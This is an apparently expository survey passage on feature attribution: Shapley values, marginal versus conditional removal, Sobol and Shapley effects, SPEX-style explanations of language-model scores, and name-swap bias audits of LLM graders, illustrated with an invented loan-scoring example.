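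Two inputs always affect each other's attributions equally with Shapley values, but not necessarily with integrated gradients. Reporting their joint effect separately avoids having to divide it between them. Belahcen and Mussard show that how it is divided can matter for individual borrowers. In one German Credit example, an applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. Compared with an equal split of the joint effect, their method shifts 7.4% of the total improvement in the score from the credit history to the account.

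Oh instead describes how each input acts in a particular case. The method compares an input's standalone effect with its effect in context. The standalone effect is the average change in score from copying the applicant's answer into other people's records. The effect in context is the average change from replacing the applicant's answer with other people's. For the applicant who scores 60, late payments have a standalone effect of 15 points and an effect of 20 in context, so high debt amplifies their effect. For an applicant with late payments and low debt, the figures are 15 and 10, and Oh would label late payments "gated" because low debt partly switches off their effect. Other labels cover inputs that are inactive, act alone, are redundant or have their direction reversed.

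In tests on random forests for insurance, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals, 45% to 57% of pairs of inputs with nearly identical Shapley values had different labels. This comparison used only the most reliable labels, which covered 812 of 3,360 entries. On artificial data, the labels were correct for 74% of redundant inputs and 76% of gated ones, while the two kinds couldn't be told apart from the interaction figures alone. The same labelling rules worked about as well when applied to Shapley interactions, so the improvement comes mainly from comparing an input with the rest of the case.

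In the insurance model, the effect of smoking on predicted medical charges depended on a person's other characteristics. These added an average of $7,198 to the effect for seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and reduced it by an average of $8,804 for smokers with an index below 30. These figures describe the model and do not establish what smoking costs.

Across six datasets and six types of model, interactions made up 42% to 79% of the effects that Oh measured. Part of that share probably comes from the choice of scale, because the classification models were explained in probabilities. The share was 52% to 79% for those models and 42% to 66% for models that predict quantities. The calculation also raises the share by preventing positive and negative interactions from cancelling, but interactions were still substantial in every dataset.

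### Explanations with guarantees

Interactions also make it harder to prove which inputs are sufficient for a decision. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sufficient set in neural networks that add up functions of one or more inputs. If each function uses only one input, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The paper proves that letting even small groups of inputs interact makes the problem as hard as it is for general neural networks, where the number of checks can grow exponentially.

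Explanations are easier to check if the model's inputs are restricted to small groups, with interactions only inside each group. Another option is to require a stricter guarantee, in which an input that isn't held fixed may take a different value in each function that uses it. Suppose a score is the sum of two functions, and changing one input moves the first from −2 to 3 and the second from 3 to −2. The score is always 1, so the decision doesn't change. The stricter test adds the two worst values, gets −4 and rejects the explanation. This test is easier to check because the analyst can examine each function separately, but the explanation may include more inputs than necessary.

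Refaeli and colleagues compared both approaches on nine datasets with methods that remove inputs one at a time and check whether the decision is still guaranteed. With restricted models, their explanations were smaller on average for all nine datasets and faster to find for seven. On German Credit, their explanations used 31% of the inputs, compared with 55% and 66% for the two alternatives, and took 216 seconds to find, compared with 1,620 and 3,064. The stricter guarantee gave the smallest explanations on only four datasets.

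The main guarantees cover only small changes to the inputs that aren't held fixed, so they don't extend to every possible applicant. The method also requires a network built from separate functions, so a lender couldn't apply it directly to an existing boosted-tree model. Raising the limit on interactions from two inputs to four improved the bicycle-rental model only slightly, from 0.916 to 0.930 on the accuracy measure, and made the smallest explanation much harder to find.

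## Inputs that are statistically dependent

In most of the examples so far, the applicants' answers have been independent. Suppose instead that everyone who has moved recently has late payments, and nobody else does. High debt is still independent of both. The formula still doesn't use M, and the applicant with all three problems still scores 60. But the credit for that score now depends on how the analyst drops an input.

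### Two ways to drop an input

Calculating a Shapley value requires the expected score when only some answers are known, so the analyst has to fill in the others. In marginal removal, the analyst draws the missing answers from the whole population. In conditional removal, the analyst draws them only from applicants who match the known answers. The two methods give the same result when the inputs are independent.

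In this example, marginal and conditional removal give different results when the analyst knows about the move but not the late payments. Under marginal removal, half of the draws have late payments, so the expected score stays at 30. Under conditional removal, the expected score rises to 45 because every recent mover has late payments, and so every draw does too.

| Known answers | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
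|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Late payments | 45 | 45 |
| Recent move | 30 | 45 |
| High debt | 40 | 40 |
| Late payments and recent move | 45 | 45 |
| Late payments and high debt | 60 | 60 |
| Recent move and high debt | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

Learning about the move never changes the marginal figures, so the credits are still 17.5 points for late payments, 12.5 for high debt and zero for the move. Under conditional removal, whichever comes first, late payments or the move, gets all the credit for both.

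| Order of revealing | Late payments | Recent move | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, move, debt | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Late payments, debt, move | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Move, late payments, debt | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Move, debt, late payments | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Debt, late payments, move | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Debt, move, late payments | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 8.33 | 8.33 | 13.33 |

An input that the formula doesn't contain now gets as much credit as late payments, and high debt moves from second place to first.

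This can happen even when the association is imperfect. If 75% of recent movers have late payments, compared with 25% of everyone else, conditional removal gives the move 4.17 points and gives late payments and high debt 12.92 each. If the association is any stronger, high debt ranks first.

### The argument for marginal removal

Lundberg and Lee defined their Shapley values with conditional removal, but their software used marginal removal as an approximation because it is much easier to calculate. Other researchers then tried to make the approximation more accurate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that these attempts were mistaken because marginal removal is the right definition.

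They distinguish a fact about a person from the value that someone enters into the program. Anyone can enter a different value without changing the applicant's life. Debt and late payments may be causally connected in many ways in that life, but within the program the only causal relationship runs from the inputs to the score.

The next premise is that crediting an input means asking what happens to the score when that input takes the applicant's value. This question is about what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls an intervention, in which someone sets a quantity to a value instead of observing that it has that value. Keeping some inputs and dropping the rest therefore means setting the kept inputs and letting the others vary.

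An intervention breaks the association between the inputs it sets and the ones it leaves alone. Among real applicants, those who moved recently are more likely to have paid late. But if a clerk types "yes" in the box for a recent move, the answer in the box for late payments doesn't change. The dropped inputs should therefore follow their usual distribution, including any associations among themselves, an approach called marginal removal.

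Janzing and colleagues support the argument with an even simpler model, whose score is just its first input. A second input always matches the first. When both are 1, the score is half a point above average, and conditional removal gives each input a quarter of a point, even though the model ignores the second. This doesn't strictly violate the null-input axiom, which gives no credit to an input that never changes the score, because the axiom applies to the table of expected scores and not to the model. Under conditional removal, the second input does change the expected scores. Shapley values satisfy the axioms under either kind of removal, so the axioms can't settle which kind to use.

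Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of removal on linear models, including models trained on smartphone motion data. They measured each method's error against a known answer, the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Marginal removal came closer. But for a linear model, marginal removal would give exactly this answer if calculated perfectly, so the test measures how much the two methods differ without establishing which is right.

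### The argument for conditional removal

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want the expected score to be the best estimate someone could make from the known answers alone. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. In the invented population, a person who knows only whether each applicant has moved should guess 45 for movers and 15 for the others, which gives a mean squared error of 125. Marginal removal amounts to guessing 30 for everyone, which gives an error of 350.

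Aas and colleagues used artificial data to test several methods of conditional removal. With three correlated inputs and a linear model, every method beat the standard marginal version once the correlation was above 0.05. This test has the same weakness as the one by Janzing and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. It took the conditional Shapley values as the true ones, so marginal removal was bound to do worse.

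The choice between conditional and marginal removal can greatly change real explanations. Aas and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict mortgage defaults from 28 inputs summarising a year of customers' bank balances and transactions. The two methods largely agreed on inputs that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different credits to others, such as the highest checking account balance, which was closely associated with many other inputs. For one customer, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk most under conditional removal lowered it most under marginal removal.

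Conditional removal can also reveal proxies, which are inputs that stand in for information the model doesn't receive. A lender that never asks about race can still treat racial groups differently by using the applicant's neighbourhood. Marginal removal would always give race zero credit, since the model doesn't use it. Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers consider this zero correct, while others consider it a failure to detect indirect influence.

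Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, applied a form of conditional removal to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but they added it to the inputs under study for 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. In their analysis, race raised the predicted risk of every Black defendant and lowered that of every white defendant.

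These credits show that race helps to predict the COMPAS rating even when some other facts are known, but not how the program produced the rating. The data included age, gender, prior arrests and the seriousness of the charge, but COMPAS also used other information, so race may get credit that belongs to the missing inputs. Mase and colleagues also think the data is probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

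### Impossible applicants

Marginal removal also requires the analyst to score movers without late payments when calculating the expected score of someone who has moved, but no such people exist. Mase and colleagues give other examples of impossible cases that mixing answers can create, such as a person who finished high school before being born, or a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's scores for them are extrapolations and may be meaningless.

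The effect on the credits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the lender adds a rule to the formula that gives 70 extra points to anyone who has moved recently but has no late payments. No real applicant's score changes, but under marginal removal the applicant's late payments now get zero credit and the recent move gets all 17.5 points. The conditional credits stay the same.

A dishonest lender could hide discrimination by exploiting the artificial cases that explanation software creates. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Slack and others built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on these artificial cases, so the explanations made the models look fair.

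Shuffling also creates impossible cases, so permutation importance has the same weakness. With the 70-point rule, shuffling the answers about moving gives the extra points to a quarter of applicants. The permutation importance of a recent move rises from zero to 1,225, higher than the 675 for late payments, although the model scores every real applicant as before.

A trained model returns a prediction for every combination of input values, including combinations missing from its training data. Mase and colleagues therefore suggest treating permutation importance as a one-way test. If shuffling an input barely affects accuracy, the input probably matters little to the predictions. A large loss of accuracy may mean that the input matters, or only that the model extrapolates badly to the unfamiliar combinations that shuffling creates.

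Conditional removal avoids impossible cases, but its results depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues point out that if two inputs always match, a program that uses both can be rewritten to use only one without changing any real score. In the invented example, conditional removal gives late payments 17.5 points if the analyst leaves the recent move off the list and 8.33 if the analyst includes it. With nine identical records of late payments, each would get 1.72 points, and high debt would get 14.5. An organisation could therefore make a sensitive input look unimportant by including several close substitutes for it in the analysis.

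### True to the model or true to the data?

Some researchers try to settle the dispute by saying that marginal removal is true to the model and conditional removal is true to the data. This distinction is useful because the two methods measure different things. Marginal removal never credits an input that the program ignores, while conditional removal gives the same result for any two programs that agree on all real applicants.

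But the labels are too strong. Marginal removal also depends on the data, because the analyst draws the missing answers from the population. If only 10% of applicants had high debt, it would credit the applicant's high debt with 22.5 points and late payments with 15.5, reversing their order even though the program is the same. Marginal removal also reflects parts of the model that no real applicant reaches.

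Conditional removal still explains the model's score, not the outcomes in the data. A recent move gets credit because it helps to predict the score, even if the score predicts defaults poorly. With many inputs, the analyst also has to estimate which answers tend to occur together, so the credits partly reflect the assumptions behind that estimate.

The choice between marginal and conditional removal should depend on the purpose. Marginal removal is more suitable for checking which inputs a program responds to, provided the artificial cases are realistic. It is also safer for advising applicants, who should not expect a better score from changing an answer that the program ignores. Conditional removal is more useful for finding out what an input reveals about the score, including through proxies. Neither method is enough to show what would happen if the facts of an applicant's life changed,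 which causal Shapley values aim to show.

### Shares of the variance

Dependence is also a problem for Sobol indices, because the inputs' shares of the variance no longer add up to the total. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, discuss a generalised functional ANOVA that still divides the variance but can give a negative share to an input that the model uses. That input would then rank below one that the model ignores, whose share would be zero.

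The generalised version also fails if some combinations of inputs never occur. In one of Owen and Prieur's examples, a model predicts a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. Male turtles can't carry eggs, so an analyst can't change the egg input for a male without describing a turtle that couldn't exist.

They recommend Shapley effects instead. The analyst calculates Shapley values as before, but the quantity to divide is now the score's variance. The value of a group of inputs is the variance that knowing them explains:

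v(S) = Var(E[Y | the inputs in S])

If the inputs are independent, each gets the variance it contributes alone plus an equal share of the variance from every interaction it belongs to. In the original population, late payments get (225 + 12.5)/350 = 0.679, and high debt gets (100 + 12.5)/350 = 0.321. Each figure lies between the input's first-order and total Sobol indices.

When the recent move always matches late payments, the results are as follows.

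| Measure | Late payments | Recent move | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.286 | 1.571 |
| Total Sobol index | 0 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Shapley effect | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

The first-order indices count the same information twice. The total index for late payments is zero because the move already contains the same information, as the lender's duplicate record did earlier. A total index of zero therefore no longer means the analyst can safely fix the input at one value.

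The Shapley effects add up to 1 and are never negative. Late payments and the move must have equal effects because each determines the other, while high debt has the same effect by coincidence. Owen and Prieur give an extreme example in which the score is the second input plus a million times the first, and the first input is always a million times the second. The two inputs have equal Shapley effects despite their very different weights. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because either input alone is enough to work out the score.

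Shapley effects are defined using conditional averages, so they can't show whether a model uses an input. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider a model with two normally distributed inputs. The score equals the first input, and the second is unused but has a correlation of ρ with the first. The Shapley effects are 1 − ρ²/2 for the first input and ρ²/2 for the second, so at a correlation of 0.8 the unused input gets 32% of the score's variance. Its total Sobol index is zero, which correctly shows that the analyst can leave it out.

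Iooss and Prieur also show that Shapley effects don't always lie between the two Sobol indices when inputs are correlated. But a Shapley effect close to zero still means that the input contributes almost nothing through interactions or through its association with other inputs.

### Grouping associated inputs

The simplest remedy is to treat closely associated inputs as a single input. If the analyst always reveals late payments and the recent move together, the pair gets 17.5 points and high debt gets 12.5. Marginal and conditional removal give the same figures because the pair is independent of debt. The Shapley effects also return to 0.679 and 0.321. The analyst never creates an impossible applicant, because both answers always come from the same person.

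Aas and colleagues instead calculate a conditional Shapley value for each input, then add up the values in each group. In the invented example, this gives the pair 16.67 points instead of 17.5. The totals differ because high debt comes first in a third of the orders when there are three separate inputs, but in half when there are two groups. Adding the values afterwards is convenient, but the total still depends on how many similar inputs the analyst listed.

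For the mortgage model, Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 inputs into 12 groups using rank correlation, which measures how consistently two inputs rise and fall together. Someone has to decide how strongly two inputs must be associated to share a group, and if the groups are still associated with each other, they must also choose between marginal and conditional removal. Grouping also hides which member of a group the model uses. This is a drawback if one member is a protected characteristic, but it may be an advantage if retraining could easily make the model switch from one member to another.

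### Modelling which answers go together

With many inputs, few or no real cases match an applicant on every known answer, so conditional removal usually requires a model of the inputs themselves. In principle, this model has to cover every possible group of known answers.

Aas and colleagues propose several solutions. If the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, standard formulas give the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones. Another method applies the same formulas after transforming each input to follow a normal distribution. A third assumes no particular distribution and gives more weight to training cases that resemble the applicant on the known inputs. It worked well when only a few inputs were known but poorly when more were known, because close matches became rare.

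Their preferred method uses similar cases when up to three inputs are known and formulas for the normal distribution otherwise. In a simulation with ten inputs and skewed distributions, its average error against the true conditional values was 0.20, compared with 1.18 for both the marginal method and a version of TreeSHAP meant to account for dependence. Kumar and colleagues explain that this version of TreeSHAP follows the branches of the trees, which hold no information about inputs the model doesn't use. For a tree that uses only late payments and debt, it would give a recent move zero credit, as marginal removal does.

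*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier joined Janzing in arguing for marginal removal, and the new method still treats dropping inputs as an intervention. But it uses a second model, trained to recognise unrealistic cases, to discard them before averaging the scores. Changes to the scores of impossible applicants, such as the 70-point rule, then don't affect the credits.

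The compromise can still credit inputs the model doesn't use. If the recent move always matches late payments, discarding the impossible applicants leaves only movers with late payments, so the move gets 8.33 points, as it does with conditional removal. If they match only 75% of the time, every combination of answers occurs. An analyst who accepts them all as realistic discards nothing, and the move gets zero. Between these two cases, the credit depends on how rare a combination must be before the analyst rejects it.

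### Using only real cases

Cohort Shapley, the method that Mase and colleagues applied to COMPAS, uses no artificial cases. The analyst starts with everyone in the data and narrows the group, or cohort, to people who resemble the applicant on one input after another. The expected score at each step is the average for the people who remain. For the invented applicant, the average starts at 30, rises to 45 among people with late payments, stays at 45 among those who have also moved, and reaches 60 among those who also have high debt. Averaging the changes over all orders gives 8.33, 8.33 and 13.33. Conditional removal gives the same results because resembling the applicant on a yes-or-no input means having the same answer.

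For a quantity such as income, someone has to decide which values count as similar. Mase and colleagues suggest dividing such inputs into a few bands. They prefer this explicit choice to a second black box that estimates which values tend to occur together. People can then question the definition of similarity for each input separately.

The method needs only the inputs and scores of a set of cases, so outsiders can use it to audit a secret model. It can also explain prediction errors. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted, and white defendants more often. On average, knowing a defendant's race lowered the error, measured as the actual outcome minus the predicted one, by 3.6 percentage points for Black defendants and raised it by 5.4 points for white defendants.

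The main difficulty is that cohorts shrink quickly. Ten inputs with five bands each have almost 10 million combinations, so in most datasets the applicant would soon be the only person left. The average score is then exact for that applicant, but the averages just before it may come from only two or three people. Mase and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly giving the cases random weights and recalculating the credits, and found more uncertainty for one defendant than for a group. Using real cases also doesn't protect against errors in the records, since an impossible person recorded by mistake will be in the cohorts too.

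## Scores given by language models

Language models now score essays, job applications and other models' answers. In 2026, leading economics journals began using a language-model service to check the technical quality of papers before publication (Popov, 2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*). The input to these models is text, which isn't divided into columns like a loan file. To explain a score, an analyst must first decide what counts as one input and what to replace it with when removing it.

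### Units and replacements

An input can be a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model processes), a whole word, a sentence or a stated fact. Suppose a lender gives a language model this application: "Maria has never missed a payment. Her debts are high." Suppose the model returns the invented score for the facts in the text and, if a fact is missing from the text, averages the scores for yes and no. The application has high debt and no late payments, so it scores 20.

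| Change to the text | New text about payments | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "never" | Maria has missed a payment. | 60 | +40 |
| Replace "never" with a blank | Maria has ___ missed a payment. | 40 | +20 |
| Delete "missed" | Maria has never a payment. | 40 | +20 |
| Delete the sentence | (none) | 40 | +20 |
| State the opposite fact | Maria has missed several payments. | 60 | +40 |

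Deleting "never" reverses the information about payments, while deleting the whole sentence removes it, so the same fact gets 40 points of credit in the first case and 20 in the second.

The choice of unit also affects the explanation. If the analyst treats "never" and "missed" as separate inputs and deletes both, the text says only that Maria has a payment, and the score is 40. Restoring "never" first changes nothing, but restoring it after "missed" lowers the score from 60 to 20, so its Shapley value is −20. Restoring "missed" raises the score by 20 if it comes first and lowers it by 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. Someone who reads only these values would conclude that "missed" doesn't matter, even though its interaction with "never" is −40.

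*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives a similar example, a review containing "never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" make the review positive only in combination, but methods that assign one number to each word credit them separately.

Every replacement has drawbacks. Kang and colleagues replace each removed word with an unknown-word marker, but a text full of these markers is as unrealistic as the impossible applicants described earlier. Deleting a whole sentence leaves normal English, but an application that doesn't mention payments may look suspicious. Stating the opposite fact is the most natural edit, but it measures the effect of reversing the fact rather than removing it, and it can contradict the rest of the text.

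Removing a word may also leave the same information elsewhere in the text. If the name "Maria" is removed, the word "her" still shows the applicant's gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which demographic identity could still be inferred from the prose of résumés after identifying details were removed.

The analyst also needs a number to explain. If the model gives a rating, the analyst can average the ratings from repeated calls, because the same text may get different ratings. For a written answer, Kang and colleagues measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer when given the altered text.

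### Finding the few combinations that matter

Masking words in a 100-word text, which means replacing them with a marker, can produce about 1.3 × 10³⁰ versions. Even the groups of five or fewer words number about 79 million. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing every group by assuming that only a few have a noticeable effect.

It uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the score as a sum of terms, one for each group of words:

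f(m) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|T ∩ m|

Here m is the set of masked words, T runs over all groups of words, and |T ∩ m| is the number of words in T that are masked. Masking one more word in T changes the sign of T's term but not its size. For "never" and "missed", the constant is 40, the term for "never" is −10, the term for "missed" is 0 and the term for the pair is −10. The full text scores 40 − 10 + 0 − 10 = 20. Masking "never" changes both −10 terms to +10, so the score rises to 60.

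The usual explanations can be calculated from these coefficients. In this example, the Shapley value of "never" is twice its coefficient, and the interaction is four times the pair's coefficient. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX kept an average of about 114 coefficients out of at least 3 × 10³⁸ possible ones.

To find the large coefficients, the program sets up eight switches, each of which masks a random half of the words. If two switches mask the same word, they cancel out and the word stays visible. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 texts, and the language model scores each one. Transforming these scores gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many groups. Because large coefficients are rare, many totals include only one large coefficient.

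The program then works out which group a large coefficient belongs to. In each round, it reverses the masking of a large set of words in all 256 texts, so that masked words become visible and visible ones masked, then scores the texts again. The total changes sign if the group contains an odd number of those words. SPEX chooses the sets with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs 55 rounds for a 1,000-word text. Reversing one word at a time would also identify the group, but would take 1,000 rounds. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which can occur when smaller coefficients fall into the same total. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the basic decoder can identify a three-word group even if two signs are wrong.

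The last step is recovery. The program uses three independent sets of switches, so each group contributes to one total in each set. When the program identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from all three totals. This may leave another total with a single large coefficient, and the program continues until it finds no more.

The whole procedure takes 31,488 model calls for a 100-word text (three sets of 256 texts, each scored in 41 rounds) and 43,008 for a 1,000-word text, about 37% more.

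Kang and colleagues tested the results on 10,000 random maskings of each text. The table shows the share of the variance in the model's output that each method explained.

| Text | Length | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Passages with questions that need counting or arithmetic | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
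| Wikipedia articles with questions | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX has a smaller advantage over methods that include interactions. For articles of 32 to 63 sentences, a method that checks every pair accounted for 0.59 of the variance and SPEX for 0.57, but checking every pair was impractical for longer texts. The models tested, DistilBERT from 2019 and a version of Llama 3.2 from 2024, were small and old by current standards. Because random masking hides about half of the words, the test provides little information about small edits to a normal text.

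In one case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. A final sentence added that pulling it might cause strain, which should have helped the model answer correctly. Llama 3.2 was right only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX found that many of the words in that sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers checked this more directly by deleting the sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%.

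### Fewer calls with boosted trees

Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using another regularity. If a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one of its words usually do too. In the paper's tests on film reviews and image captions, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller groups on average.

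Boosted trees are good at learning this kind of pattern because they are built one split at a time. ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the language model's outputs and trains boosted trees to predict those outputs from the list of masked words. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tasks.

ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls to the model. In the main tests, a text with 100 inputs would need between 1,300 and 5,300 calls. With the same number of calls, ProxySPEX's explanations were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear formula without interactions. Its trees do worse when a large group matters but its smaller groups don't, as in an exclusive-or rule, so an analyst should check how well the trees predict new maskings before relying on the coefficients.

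A newer method, ProxySHAP, also estimates the part of the output that the trees miss. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that it had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. They recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, it can add more noise than it removes unless the number of model calls is very large. Scoring groups of three among 100 words would take well more than 10,000 calls.

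These methods still produce lists of word combinations that are hard to read. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) write that SPEX, which Yu helped develop, has been tested on only a handful of datasets, and that its combinations don't correspond directly to the lists of relevant facts that people marked for comparison.

### Changing one stated fact

An auditor often wants to know how one fact, such as an applicant's name, affects the score, rather than how every word does. The auditor can change that fact, keep everything else the same and compare the scores. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending out résumés that are identical except for the name.

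In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether names that signal race and gender affect language models' judgments in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher than white applicants', and their chance of being shortlisted was 0.2 percentage points lower.

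The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any name. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

An average near zero can also hide effects on individual cases. Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Some filenames named a person or an AI model as the source. Each model marked each document 152 times under each filename, for a total of 10,944 marks. Changing the filename typically shifted marks by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but marks for the same document under two filenames could differ by as much as 0.85.

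Gemini scored a file "from Chen" 0.05 points lower on average than one "from Sergey", but the effect of the name depended on the document. An exam answer scored 0.24 points higher when it was "from Chen", while a book extract scored 0.35 points lower. Popov used only four documents, so choosing different ones could easily have changed the average.

The effect also depended on how the text reached the model. Popov tried three ways of giving the exam answer to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

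| Delivery | No source in filename | "Claude" in filename | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through an outside service | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, through another Claude model | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

This comparison covers one document and one model, but it is a good reason to test a scoring system in the form an organisation actually uses.

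*Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar instability in summaries of résumés. Changing the candidate's name affected how favourably a model described the same qualifications, but no group consistently gained or lost.

Income and institutions have had clearer effects. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), models rated a low-income student up to 0.59 points lower for graduation planning than someone described only as "a student". *Justice in Judgment* (2025) changed the authors' affiliations on scientific papers. Those attributed to high-status institutions got better reviews, and some rejected papers moved above the acceptance threshold. An older study of ChatGPT 3.5, described in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), found that a student's race, social class and type of school changed the score for identical writing.

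If changing a fact shifts the score, that fact influences the score, but the influence is not necessarily wrong. Income, for example, is relevant to a loan but not to the quality of an essay. Other facts are harder to classify, such as an employer's name, which might suggest a person's social background but might also indicate job security. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes 24,000 simulated credit applications that vary the applicant's employer, university and city, among other details, while keeping income and loan size fixed.

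Auditors can signal the same fact in several ways. For example, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) indicates ethnicity either with a line at the top of a CV or through the candidate's name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, so a result for names can't be assumed to hold for race in general.

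### The reasons a model gives

Language models can also explain their own scores in words. Kang and colleagues set these explanations aside because they are more output from the same model, with the same limitations. But an analyst can compare them with measured effects. If a model gives Maria's good payment record as the reason for her low risk score, replacing it with a poor one should raise the score. If changing her name also changes the score but the explanation doesn't mention her name, the explanation is incomplete.

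A stated reason can fail this test and still be correct. Under the earlier rule, which gives 60 to anyone with late payments or high debt, a model might cite late payments for an applicant who has both. Removing the late payments alone wouldn't change the score, so the analyst has to change the debt as well to see their effect.

An edit to the prompt that changes a language model's score can also change its explanation. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT marked the same third-grade essay twice, with one word in the prompt changed from "White" to "Black". The student described as white got a higher score, and the written feedback also differed. The difference in feedback can't have come from the essay, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

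Small influences are unlikely to appear in any explanation of a single score. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same file under the same filename repeatedly, most scores fell between 0.5 points below their average and 0.7 above it. A shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points from changing the filename is therefore visible only across many calls, and each call contains only one filename.

The way an analyst asks for a reason can also change the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what they thought an earlier request was for. Some requests compared racial groups but disguised the comparison by giving the candidates different qualifications. When the question was multiple choice, the models called 70% of these requests fairness tests, but they also gave that answer for 74% of similar requests with no racial comparison. When they answered in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised comparisons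 fairness tests. The questions were about the purpose of a request rather than the reasons for a score, but a list of possible reasons could prompt a model in the same way.

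## Testing whether an attribution is right

A program can calculate an attribution without error and still give a misleading explanation. Researchers judge explanations by at least three standards. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does. It is stable if it changes little when the analyst repeats the sampling or retrains the model. It is useful if it helps someone do a task better, such as spotting a fraudulent payment. Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the others. If a lender told every refused applicant that late payments were the reason, the explanation would be stable but false for anyone without late payments.

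### When methods disagree

An obvious check is to explain the same score with several methods and see whether they agree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and others compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the inputs are ranked in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

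Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the applicant who scores 60, the credit for late payments is 17.5, 30 or 40 points depending on the baseline and the method, and each figure is the correct answer to a different question. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, because two methods that fill in missing answers in the same way can share the same fault. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, the analyst has to compare it with the model's behaviour.

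### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, the analyst removes the inputs one at a time, from most to least credited, and records the score after each removal. If the most credited inputs are the ones that matter most, the score should fall quickly towards the baseline. An insertion test starts at the baseline and restores the inputs in the same order.

Suppose the analyst removes an input by switching the applicant's answer to "no". Removing late payments, then high debt, then the recent move gives scores of 20, 10 and 10, with an average of 13.3. Starting with high debt gives 30, 10 and 10, with an average of 16.7. Starting with the move and then removing late payments gives 60, 20 and 10, with an average of 30. The lowest average is best, so the test correctly favours the explanation that ranks late payments first and the move last. But the test uses only the order of the inputs, so credits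 of 49 for late payments and 1 for high debt would do as well as 30 and 20.

The result also depends on how the test removes inputs. In the earlier example population, everyone who has moved recently has late payments, and nobody else does. There, late payments rank first by Shapley value with marginal removal, which draws replacement values from the whole population. High debt ranks first with conditional removal, which draws them only from applicants who match on the remaining inputs. The table shows the average score after each deletion.

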